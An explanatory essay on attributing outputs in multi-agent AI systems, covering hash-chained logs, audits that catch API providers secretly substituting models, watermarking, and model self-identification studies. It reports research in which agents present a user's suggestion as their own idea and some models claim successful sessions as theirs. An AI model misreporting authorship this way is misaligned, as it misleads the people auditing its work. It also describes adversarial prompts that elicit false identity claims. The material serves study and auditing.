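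Protection against later tampering is rarer than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed didn't report signed or tamper-evident traces. A reader therefore has to trust whoever holds the log. One common defence is a hash chain, which Otsuka and colleagues describe in a system that records updates to a model. Each record *r*ₜ gets a hash that also covers the previous one:

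*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old record changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere can detect the change. But the chain can't show whether an entry was false when it was logged, or whether an event was never logged at all.

Missing events are the hardest to find. Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, because missing events leave no record. They suggest scoring a logging system against a test run in which a reference harness records everything. For an ordinary run, Dana can compare logs that different systems kept. If the file store shows a draft appearing at 9:31 but no run's log records writing it, an event is missing. She can also look for impossible orderings, such as a run using a file before the file existed.

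For the warning, the harness's start event and the file store's write event would show that security-writer's run was part of the chain, regardless of what either agent reported. If the link to Priya's audit rests only on a citation that security-writer generated, Dana should treat the link as an unverified claim until she has compared the warning with the audit and checked that the run opened the audit.

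## Attributing by the model that generated the output

The model-identity criterion attributes the draft of Dana's report, which Security-writer's run produced, to the weights that generated its tokens. Dana could correctly call those weights "Claude", "Claude Opus" or "Claude Opus 4.8", or identify them by the hash of their file, but each name groups the draft with a different set of texts. She therefore has to decide how specifically to name the model before she looks for evidence.

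### Five ways to name a model

Someone attributing an output to a model can name the developer, the model family, the version, the exact weights, or the weights together with the decoding settings, in order from least to most specific. Decoding settings are the rules software uses to pick a token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked.

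Say that checker, the agent that reviews Dana's reports, runs on Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba publishes this model's weights, so many companies can host it, and Dana's firm rents it from one of them. Four ordinary changes would affect the attribution differently:

| Change | Developer | Family | Version | Exact weights | Weights plus decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes the model on its old audits | Disputed | Same | Disputed | New | New |
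| The host quietly moves to a newer Qwen release | Same | Same | New | New | New |
| The host compresses the weights to save memory | Same | Same | Same | New | New |
| The host raises the temperature | Same | Same | Same | Same | New |

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Alibaba did nearly all of the training and the firm did the last part, so either could claim to be the developer, and a careful record includes both the original model and the fine-tune. An unannounced update is more likely to mislead, because the model name in the firm's settings may not change. If checker starts missing a certain kind of flaw in June, a firm that tracks only the model family will see no model change that could explain it.

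According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, honest hosts choose their own decoding settings, including temperature, limits on unlikely tokens and penalties for repetition, usually without documenting them. Some also add a system prompt. Two services can therefore run the same weights and produce noticeably different text. Otsuka and colleagues would still give both services the same model-level identity. The developer's name is enough for a complaint to the supplier, and the model-level identity suits someone who wants to know what a developer trained, but it is too coarse for someone trying to reproduce a mistake.

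### Ranking the evidence

| Rank | Evidence | Finest grain it usually supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's records and signed metadata | Weights plus decoding | The provider has to be honest and willing to share them |
| 2 | The model field in an API response | Version | A dishonest reseller can put any name there |
| 3 | Statistical tests on repeated queries | Version, and sometimes a change in the weights | The result describes a service, not one response |
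| 4 | The style of a single text | Developer | New or obscure models look like famous ones |
| 5 | The model's own statement | Family | The model may repeat whatever its training or prompt suggests |

The provider's records come first because only the provider can see which weights file its servers loaded, but even a signed record doesn't prove that the right weights ran. A model card, a developer's description of a model's training and intended use, is even weaker evidence. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

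The model field is also a claim, but it describes the particular response that Dana received. It should normally be enough to identify the model when a draft came directly from Anthropic. If the firm buys from a reseller it has no reason to trust, the second and third rows switch places, because a reseller that swaps models can also write the field.

### Tests for a substituted model

*Substitution* means that a service charges for one model and secretly answers with another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", services that use their own credentials to resell access to proprietary models without documenting where the requests go, and directly audits 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests). Unusual behaviour from a service shows only that something differs from the official one, which is not enough to support an accusation of substitution. The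 paper reports evidence of substitution only when the output's fingerprint, a pattern typical of one model, matches a specific alternative.

A provider can make substitution hard to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that send only some requests to the cheaper model, or that recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model. A compressed version of the advertised model is also hard to detect, because it can behave much like the original.

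*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) separates two tasks. Fingerprinting works out which model produced some outputs, whereas auditing checks whether a service runs the model it advertises. An audit can therefore fail a service without naming the substitute. *API-TAIL* is an audit of this kind, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts to the service and collects one response to each.
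2. The auditor runs each response through a local copy of the advertised model and computes how improbable its tokens are.
3. A program finds the one temperature at which these scores balance out across the whole batch.
4. The program counts the responses that are still very improbable and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

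The score for one response is

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ *σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives to token *t*, *H*ₜ is the value *s*ₜ would have on average if that model had picked the token, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. A response counts as improbable if *z* is above 3. The third step removes most of the honest variation, because a host's settings shift all the responses together. A substitute instead leaves a few responses that stay improbable at any temperature.

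On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request style. Two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, never detected it under the same calibration with short responses. However, TokenRhythm adapted those methods itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

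The audit performed worst when Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B. It detected the substitution 69% of the time when one outside host served the older model and the prompts resembled ordinary use, but never when the developer's own platform served it, even with 400 requests. Both services offered the same release, so the difference presumably lies in how they ran it, which means that a test for a model also partly tests decoding settings.

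Dana's firm could use this method on checker's host for less than 20 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing. The firm couldn't use it on security-writer, because the method needs the advertised model's weights and Anthropic doesn't publish Opus's. The result would apply to the service as a whole rather than to individual responses. If a host replaces one response in ten at random, a failed audit doesn't show which ones were replaced, and any particular review still has a 90% chance of having come from the advertised model before anyone examines its text.

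### What a single text reveals

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, measured how well a single text identifies the model that wrote it. They used 2,542 English texts by 34 models from 11 developers. Each model responded to the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Median length ranged from 874 words for news to 2,008 for stories. Five systems, some of which had also written texts for the study, acted as detectors. They read one text at a time and named the model's developer, family and version, without a list of candidates, web access or writing samples for comparison.

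| Detector | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, texts from the other eight | Right developer, all texts | Right family, all texts | Right version, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Over 99% | 35% | 60% | 41% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 20% | 50% | 32% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 12% | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | Under 1% | 23% | 8% | Under 1% |
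| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29% | Under 1% | 11% | 3% | 0% |

Fable 5.2 named the right developer for every text from OpenAI and Google and for 99.3% of those from Anthropic. A program that always answered "Google" would score about 15% at naming the developer, which is better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did.

Exact versions were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only 1 of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The detectors usually named an older model from the same developer, probably because their training data included little or no writing from the newer ones. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both came out in 2026, so a detector given Dana's report might well identify Anthropic but would almost certainly miss the fallback. Security reports may also be harder to attribute than stories and opinion pieces.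 The models that wrote the texts ran at their default settings, so the results don't show how much a persona like Marlow's would disguise a model.

The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as a possible cause. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's but none by K3, so K3 seems to write differently from its predecessor. Detectors may also guess a famous name when they don't recognise a style. For most open-weight texts attributed to Claude, the detectors' explanations listed few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, with the same dry wit that the detectors noticed in Claude's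 texts. A separate statistical analysis of style found similar shifts, which matters because a detector's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Separating the ideas from the prose

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a text's ideas, and separately its prose, came from a human or an AI. They define ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims and their organisation, and prose as the words used to say it. If Priya discovered a weakness and security-writer wrote it up, the correct answers are "human" for the ideas and "AI" for the prose.

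On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, the three strongest models tested on the full set correctly judged whether the prose came from a human or an AI 94% to 95% of the time, and did the same for the ideas 89% to 90% of the time. IdeaLens, a detector trained to judge where ideas came from, scored 87% on ideas. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, scored 98% on prose, compared with 98% to 99% for the three models on the same kinds of document. False attributions to AI were rare, and Gemini 4 Carbon made only one when judging the prose of 9,687 human-written English documents.

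The averages for ideas are less reliable than they look because they give equal weight to four kinds of document, and one kind, AI ideas in human prose, had only 50 examples. The three models got the ideas right in 62% to 72% of those. On prose, the hardest kind was human ideas in AI prose, where they scored 81% to 83%. The benchmark counts a human text as AI prose after even a light edit, and in one dataset the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, so some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as AI prose. Others are plain mistakes. When Opus 5.5 argued that a document of this kind must predate language models because of a date in it, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

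A third task was to name the human author. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Success depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the author. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people with whom it had reported no familiarity. If Priya has published little, a detector is unlikely to identify her as the author of her paragraph in the report.

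### A 90% classifier and a rare model

A detector can be highly accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it names a particular model. Suppose the fallback affects 2% of security-writer's drafts, so Opus 4.8 writes 2% of them and Opus 5 writes 98%. The firm has a classifier that chooses between the two models and is right 90% of the time on texts from each. In 1,000 drafts, Opus 4.8 wrote 20, and the classifier recognises 18 of them. Opus 5 wrote the other 980, and the classifier wrongly attributes 98 of those to Opus 4.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Opus 4.8 wrote a draft the classifier attributes to it is

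(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

The probability that an attribution to Opus 4.8 is correct depends on how the classifier's errors are distributed among the candidates. With only two candidates, the classifier attributes every Opus 5 text it gets wrong to Opus 4.8. If there were 34 candidates and it spread its errors evenly over the 33 wrong ones, it would attribute only about 0.3% of other models' texts to Opus 4.8. The probability would then be about 86%, even though the classifier would be no more accurate overall.

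The reliability of an attribution can depend on which developer it names. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised nearly every Claude text, but it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. It was right 79% of the time when it named one of the other eight developers, so its less common answers were more reliable. These percentages would change with the mix of texts. About 12% of the texts in the study came from Claude models, but in a firm that uses almost nothing but Claude, "Anthropic" would nearly always be right.

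More texts from the same source can help. If Dana knows that one model wrote three drafts, and the classifier attributes all three to Opus 4.8, the probability that Opus 4.8 wrote them rises from 16% to about 94%, provided the classifier's errors are independent. They may not be, since three reports on the same login system could cause the same error. Looking up the model field for one draft would be quicker and more reliable.

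### Asking the model which model it is

A model can answer a question about its identity only from its training and its context, because its weights carry no label it can read. Training text written before its release can't describe it, and text generated by other chatbots may contain those chatbots' names. Developers can train a model to give the right name or put the name in the system prompt, but a name in the prompt can be wrong after a switch to another model. If security-writer's system prompt mentioned Opus 5, Opus 4.8 would read the same prompt after the switch and might well repeat the name.

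*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls a model's mistakes about its own identity "model identity confusion". Its examples include Google's Gemini-Pro claiming, when asked in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3. Later models did better at broader levels of identification, such as model family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none ever gave its exact model name. Knowing the family would not distinguish Opus 4.8 from Opus 5.

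Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to make models misidentify themselves. They wrote 12 prompts that hid a question about the model's identity inside a story, a puzzle or a picture, and ran each ten times. If a model evaded the question, another AI asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a false first-person claim ranged from almost none for GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. The share fell between successive versions in two families, from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen.

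The conversations were adversarial, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when asked directly. A single AI judge also scored the answers. The results therefore don't give the error rate for Dana's plain question, but they show that the wording of a conversation can change a model's answer without changing its weights. Krishna and Jain are interested in whether a model that gives a wrong name was distilled from the model it names. It might have been, but it could also have picked up the name from web pages that quote chatbots, so a wrong name alone is poor evidence of distillation.

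### Shared faults and shared weights

Knowing which model generated an output is most useful when the fault is in the model's weights. If Opus 4.8 misreads a certain kind of access log, the firm should recheck every report Opus 4.8 generated, whichever agent's name is on it. Searching by persona would miss the drafts that other agents produced through the same fallback, and searching by model family would add thousands of reports that Opus 5 wrote.

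Attributing outputs to a specific model version can be too fine-grained when different versions may share errors. A firm that wants an independent review should therefore be wary of using Opus 5 to check Opus 4.8. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. Kimi K3's style resembles Claude's, which suggests the two may share errors but doesn't prove it.

Model identity can't distinguish agents that run on the same weights. If the firm moves checker to Opus 5, it will run on the same weights as Marlow. With the same decoding settings, any consistent difference between their reports has to come from their instructions, memories and inputs. Even a perfect test of the weights would match both agents to every sentence either one produced. Dana would have to check the log of the run to find out which agent produced a sentence.

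## Attributing by who wrote the words

Even when Dana knows which run produced a text, the agent may not have composed every sentence in it, as with the paragraph that security-writer copied from Priya's audit. The authored-text criterion therefore has to work passage by passage, and the words in an agent's output can get there in five ways:

| How the words got there | What the agent did | Who wrote the words |
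|---|---|---|
| Generated | Chose them itself | The agent |
| Copied | Reproduced someone else's passage | The author of the original |
| Edited | Changed part of someone else's passage | Each author, for the words that author chose |
| Translated | Chose every word, but to express someone else's content | The agent for the wording, the original author for the content |
| Prefilled | Nothing, because someone inserted them into the agent's turn as if it had generated them | Whoever inserted them |

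With a full transcript, a checker can attribute most passages by comparing each one with everything the agent had read by then, such as files, tool results and messages from other agents. A long exact match is a copy, and a close match is probably an edit. A translation shares few words with its original, so the checker has to compare the meaning. Prefilled text is harder to spot because it appears in the agent's own turn. If words in that turn appear in a request to the model before they appear in any response, they came from whoever built the request.

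### What a word count leaves out

The simplest way to assign credit for these passages is to count tokens. If the warning has 1,000 tokens, of which security-writer composed 700, Priya 200 and Marlow 100, their shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. That is a reasonable way to divide the wording, but it reflects little of the rest of the work. If security-writer had reworded Priya's paragraph instead of copying it, Priya's share would have fallen from 20% to zero, even though the finding was still hers.

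Selection is even harder to count. Suppose the draft listed thirty weaknesses and Marlow deleted all but the three that needed fixing that week. This may be the most useful thing anyone did for Dana, but a deletion adds no tokens. One word can also matter more than a page, as it would if Marlow reversed the conclusion by changing "exploitable" to "not exploitable".

A fair record of contributions needs to list separately who supplied the findings, who selected and ordered them, and who worded them. Two people can agree on all three and still disagree about whether the text is "AI-written".

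### Definitions that need not agree

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, argues that people often test for AI-written text before deciding what the phrase means. It could concern who supplied the ideas, who determined the structure, who produced or revised the words, or how much the work depended on the help. Schnell's paper is itself a good test case because it describes its own history. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro linked Schnell's question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and generated parts of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem and the direction of the argument, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. Five definitions give different answers:

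| The text is AI-written if... | Schnell's paper |
|---|---|
| any words from a model remain in it | Probably yes, since Schnell rewrote most sections but not all |
| most of the words came from a model | Probably no |
| a model generated the first draft | Partly |
| the structure or main argument came from a model | Unclear, since the model proposed structures and Schnell later reorganised the argument |
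| the writer couldn't have produced it without a model | Unknown |

Schnell expresses the problem as

*Y* = *g*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the complete history of a text, *g* is a rule and *Y* is the label "human" or "AI". A detector's developers choose *g* when they label their training examples. The detector sees only the finished text *X* and estimates *Y* from it. It can be extremely accurate and still be no help to Dana, if she needs a different *g*. A detector whose developers counted every text a model had touched as AI would be right, by its own rule, to flag Priya's audit after a grammar check.

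The other half of the argument is that *X* doesn't determine *Z*. Schnell describes attribution as "a conclusion about an unobserved history, not a property read directly from prose". In a 2023 experiment that Schnell cites, Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6%, so AI editing had made the essays look more human to them. Those detectors are now old, and Schnell also cites a later study whose purpose-built detectors showed no such bias. But the experiment still shows that a real statistical pattern in a text can have more than one cause.

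This argument has most force when nobody kept a record. If Dana's firm has the transcripts, it has observed a good part of *Z*, and Schnell recommends keeping drafts and notes for that reason. Without them, there is a limit to what anyone can infer from the text. Schnell states it for a human and an AI, but it holds for any two sources that are equally likely in advance. For Marlow and security-writer, the lowest possible error rate is

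*R* = ½ [1 − TV(*P*_M, *P*_S)]

Here *P*_M and *P*_S are the probabilities with which each agent produces every possible text, and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The best possible detector is wrong half the time if TV is 0 and 30% of the time if TV is 0.4. Perfect attribution requires a TV of 1, which means that no text could have come from both agents. Marlow and security-writer run on the same model, so their probabilities overlap heavily when their instructions and inputs are similar, and this limits the accuracy of any detector. But the firm could make their probabilities differ before either agent writes anything.

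### Implicit Execution Tracing

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, do this by giving each agent a secret key. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, is a watermark, a statistical bias in the choice of tokens that someone with the key can detect. It works as follows:

1. Each time an agent is about to produce a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. It then slightly raises or lowers the chance of each token, following a fixed pattern that also comes from the key.
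2. Later, an auditor who has all the keys repeats the shuffle for every token in the finished text, once per agent. The value of agent *a*'s pattern at the place where token *j* lands is that token's score, *x*ⱼ(*a*). Tokens that an agent generated tend to score above zero under its own key and average about zero under the others.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a sliding window of *w* tokens:

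 *f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

4. For each window, the auditor computes the margin between the best-scoring agent and the runner-up. A change-point detector keeps a running total of how far the margins lie above or below their mean. It places a boundary where this total is furthest from zero, if it exceeds a threshold, and then searches for the next boundary.
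5. Each segment between boundaries goes to the agent that scores best in it.

In a toy version, Marlow writes six tokens and security-writer writes the next six. Each token scores +1 or −1 under each key:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's key | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| Security-writer's key | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | + |

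No single token settles anything. Token 8, for example, scores +1 under both keys. With a window of four tokens that moves two tokens at a time, the averages are:

| Window | Marlow's key | Security-writer's key | Margin | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Tokens 3–6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tokens 5–8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Tokens 7–10 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
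| Tokens 9–12 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The mean margin is 0.7, so the running total starts at 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. It is furthest from zero at tokens 3–6, the last window that contains only Marlow's words, so the boundary goes after token 6. The first six tokens average 0.67 under Marlow's key and −0.33 under security-writer's. The last six average −0.33 under Marlow's key and 0.67 under security-writer's, so each agent gets credit for the half it wrote.

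Real text needs much longer windows. Nian and colleagues use 64 tokens. In a test with four agents, their method attributed 86% of tokens correctly at this width, compared with about 81% at 16 tokens. At 256 tokens, it scored 77% in one run and 64% in another, presumably because such a wide window mixes several agents' text. If Marlow had added one short sentence to security-writer's draft, the method could easily miss it.

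The main experiment used groups of four, five or six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they couldn't be told apart by model. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Nian and colleagues also asked two language models to divide the same text, and these got at most 32% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four agents. The best method without keys reached 77%. Older watermarks reached 74% to 84% when each agent had its own key, almost as well as this method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having separate keys rather than from how this method uses them.

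### Removed names and corrupted boundaries

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered authorship was good enough to use. They gave a language model transcripts of failed tasks from the Who&When benchmark and had it name the agent responsible for each failure, which people had already marked. In one condition they replaced every agent's name with "Agent". In another they joined all the messages and cut the text again at random points. The figures below are the percentage of failures for which the model named the right agent. They don't measure how much of the text the method attributed correctly.

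| How the model read the transcript | Intact, no keys | Names removed, no keys | Names removed, with keys | Boundaries corrupted, no keys | Boundaries corrupted, with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| By repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% | 35.3% |

The keys clearly help when the names are removed, but the comparison overstates their benefit, since a model that sees only "Agent" has almost no way to produce the right name. Even with the keys, the model was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. The gains with corrupted boundaries are smaller and less certain. With keys, the step-by-step method scored 37.0% on corrupted transcripts and 33.1% on intact ones, which suggests that differences of a few points could be noise.

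The method scores each token using only that token and the one before it, so a passage that Marlow copies from security-writer keeps security-writer's pattern. Under the authored-text criterion, the auditor would correctly attribute the words to security-writer, although Marlow's run generated the copy.

Priya's paragraph is more of a problem because she has no key. The method as described always picks the highest-scoring agent, so it would attribute her words to one of the agents. An auditor should set a minimum score and leave passages below it unattributed. In another test, replacing 10% of the segments with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 points, even though the auditor already knew where the boundaries were. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and going through Chinese lowered it by more than 5.

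The method requires every agent to apply its key honestly while it generates. Nian and colleagues exclude agents that suppress their signal or forge another's. The method also has to change the model's probabilities before the software draws a token, so Dana's firm couldn't add it to Opus, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The firm could add it to checker's Qwen model if it hosted that model itself.

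### One key for all of Claude

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text, but with a key for Claude as a whole. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When two words would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast", Claude would normally choose between them at random. With the watermark, the choice depends on the key and the few preceding words instead. Readers see no difference, but someone with the key can check how well the word choices fit the key.

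Marlow's note and security-writer's draft would both match this key, so it can't tell them apart, and it carries no information about the user or the conversation. It probably wouldn't reveal the fallback either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 carry the watermark from the start and that Anthropic is adding it to older ones. The list of supported models includes Opus 5 and Opus 4.8.

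Anthropic says a detected watermark means only that the content "may have been processed by Claude". Claude may not be the original author, because people also use it to proofread, translate, summarise and convert files. The watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could end up with an AI signature after Claude had cleaned up or translated them. Two days later, Anthropic explained that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, which makes the two cases quite different. If Priya writes her audit in English and Claude corrects the commas, it may choose too few words for the watermark to be detected. If she writes it in German and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole text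 is watermarked. A detector would then give a strong signal, even though all the findings are Priya's.

Search Engine Journal reports that the European Commission's guidelines exempt AI translation and grammar correction from the EU's marking requirement, so a translation can carry a mark that the law didn't require.

A missing mark proves little, because the passage may be too short, someone may have rewritten it, or it may contain mostly code and facts, which leave Claude few choices of wording. A security report contains a lot of both. Anthropic also offers the text detector only as a private preview to groups such as regulators, the media and researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output. Anyone can use a separate tool for files, which looks for a signed note in the file's metadata. But according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, that note doesn't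 identify the author of the underlying content either.

### Which texts a persona claims

If there is no watermark or log, Dana might show an agent a paragraph and ask whether the agent wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested how a model's answer depends on the character it is playing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model then read the summaries, either as one of those personas or as its ordinary Assistant, and G. recorded the probability that it would answer "Me" when asked who wrote them.

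When a persona read its own summaries, the probability of "Me" averaged 78%. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 89% and the pirate's with 5%, although the same weights had generated both. Two personas could also claim each other's text at very different rates. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's text 97% of the time, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time.

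Part of the explanation is how predictable the model finds the text. G. measured the model's average uncertainty about each next token, *H*, and compared the Assistant's with that of the persona that wrote the text:

Δ*H*ₚ = *H*_Assistant(textₚ) − *H*ₚ(textₚ)

The larger this gap, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text (correlation −0.81 across the 22 personas). For distinctive readers such as the pirate, comparing the reader's own uncertainty with the Assistant's on the same text worked better. G. tried every other persona in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well overall. G. speculates that the model in character chooses between "I wrote this" and "my usual self would have written this", with no direct way to consider the actual writer.

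Predictability can't fully explain the model's claims of authorship, because the Declaration of Independence was very easy for the model to predict, yet the model classified it as not its own. The claims also depend on more than the text. When G. altered the model's internal activity on the words *before* a summary, the average probability of "Me" for human-written summaries rose from 16% to 71%.

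Although these results come from one model judging single sentences, they give Dana reason to be cautious. Marlow and security-writer both write much like an ordinary assistant, so each might claim the other's paragraphs. The Assistant was about as willing to claim summaries from the base version of Llama as it was to claim its own. And if Marlow had lost its persona prompt, as Paul did, it might give a different answer about the same paragraph.

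### Recognising prefilled text

Prefilled text is harder to attribute because it already appears under the agent's name. Researchers and developers insert such text to steer a model or to see how it continues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice it. They began with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn, and asked the model whether the words were its own.

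Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had generated. In this experiment, a denial was therefore good evidence of an insertion, but a claim of authorship was only weak evidence against one. If half the texts were insertions, such a claim would lower the probability of an insertion only from 50% to between 39% and 48%. Results depended heavily on how the question was asked, and with the most effective prompt the model caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It sometimes went back to its usual preference without disowning the inserted text, so its behaviour could reveal an insertion even when its answer did not.

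The answers were less reliable for records of agents at work. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to identify a coding session as their own if it had succeeded, which confuses authorship with credit. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful sessions. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. A checker who pastes an old report into a new conversation may leave similar clues.

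G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used a more direct design. They asked the model a question and told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening of its response. The model had to answer, look for signs of this in its own text, and judge whether it had happened. They conclude that models trained as assistants can recognise when they are generating their own text, but that base models can't. However, they had suggested that the model look for abrupt changes of style and an unfamiliar voice, so it could have reached a correct verdict by rereading the text, much as an outside reader would.

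*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models don't rely only on rereading the text when they say whether they meant to write something. When researchers put an out-of-place word in a model's response and asked about it, the model usually called it an accident. When they repeated the test but first inserted the internal pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model claimed that it had meant to use the word. The visible text was the same both times, so the model must have been drawing on its earlier internal state. Its answer was therefore more than a guess about style, but the experiment also led the model to claim, with apparent sincerity, a word that the researchers had chosen.

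### Claiming a user's idea

Agents can also adopt a user's ideas, which neither a watermark nor a word count would detect. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks along with a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the suggestion might name the wrong file or the wrong cause. The five models tested solved between 9% and 21% fewer of these tasks than without the suggestions.

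Wu and colleagues then examined whom the agents credited for the ideas they followed. An AI judge collected every statement in which an agent attributed an idea to itself ("My proposed fix...") or to someone else ("The user suggested..."), then decided which of those statements were about the planted suggestion. The researchers ran the same analysis on the tasks without a suggestion, because an agent can come up with the same idea independently and the judge can make mistakes. In both models examined, agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often when the suggestion was present.

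In one case, the user blamed a form field for not cleaning its input, but the agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In another case, the agent described the user's suggestion as its own "gut feeling".

Some of this may be imitation rather than confusion about the source. The researchers had instructed the program that wrote the suggestions to begin each one with "I think", and an agent that repeats a suggestion may also repeat its grammar. Testing suggestions that begin "Have you checked..." would help separate imitation from confusion. Either way, the effect on someone reading a log is the same. If Dana mentions in her request that the password reset page is probably to blame, and Marlow's log later reads "my first thought was the password reset page", a developer who starts from the log will credit or blame Marlow for Dana's idea. To avoid this,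 the developer should search the whole context, including the request, for the first appearance of the idea.

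## Attributing by whom people name as the author

Suppose the transcripts show that security-writer drafted nearly all of Dana's report, and her manager then files it with "Marlow" in the author field, perhaps without ever opening the transcripts. Under the human-designation criterion, the report is now Marlow's, because a person whose job includes filing reports has named Marlow.

Naming someone as the author can create the attribution, much as a registrar's pronouncement makes a couple married. The other criteria depend on how someone made, sent or presented the output, but this one also depends on the time and on whose rules apply. Let *c*(*o*, *t*, *R*) be the set of people and agents that someone entitled to do so under rules *R* has named as author of *o* by time *t*. For Dana's report, the set was empty on Monday and contained Marlow on Tuesday, after the filing. Under the rules of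 a client who accepts only human authors, it might contain Dana. These answers are consistent because they apply to different times or rules. Anyone who finds a name in an author field therefore needs to ask who put it there, when, and under which rule.

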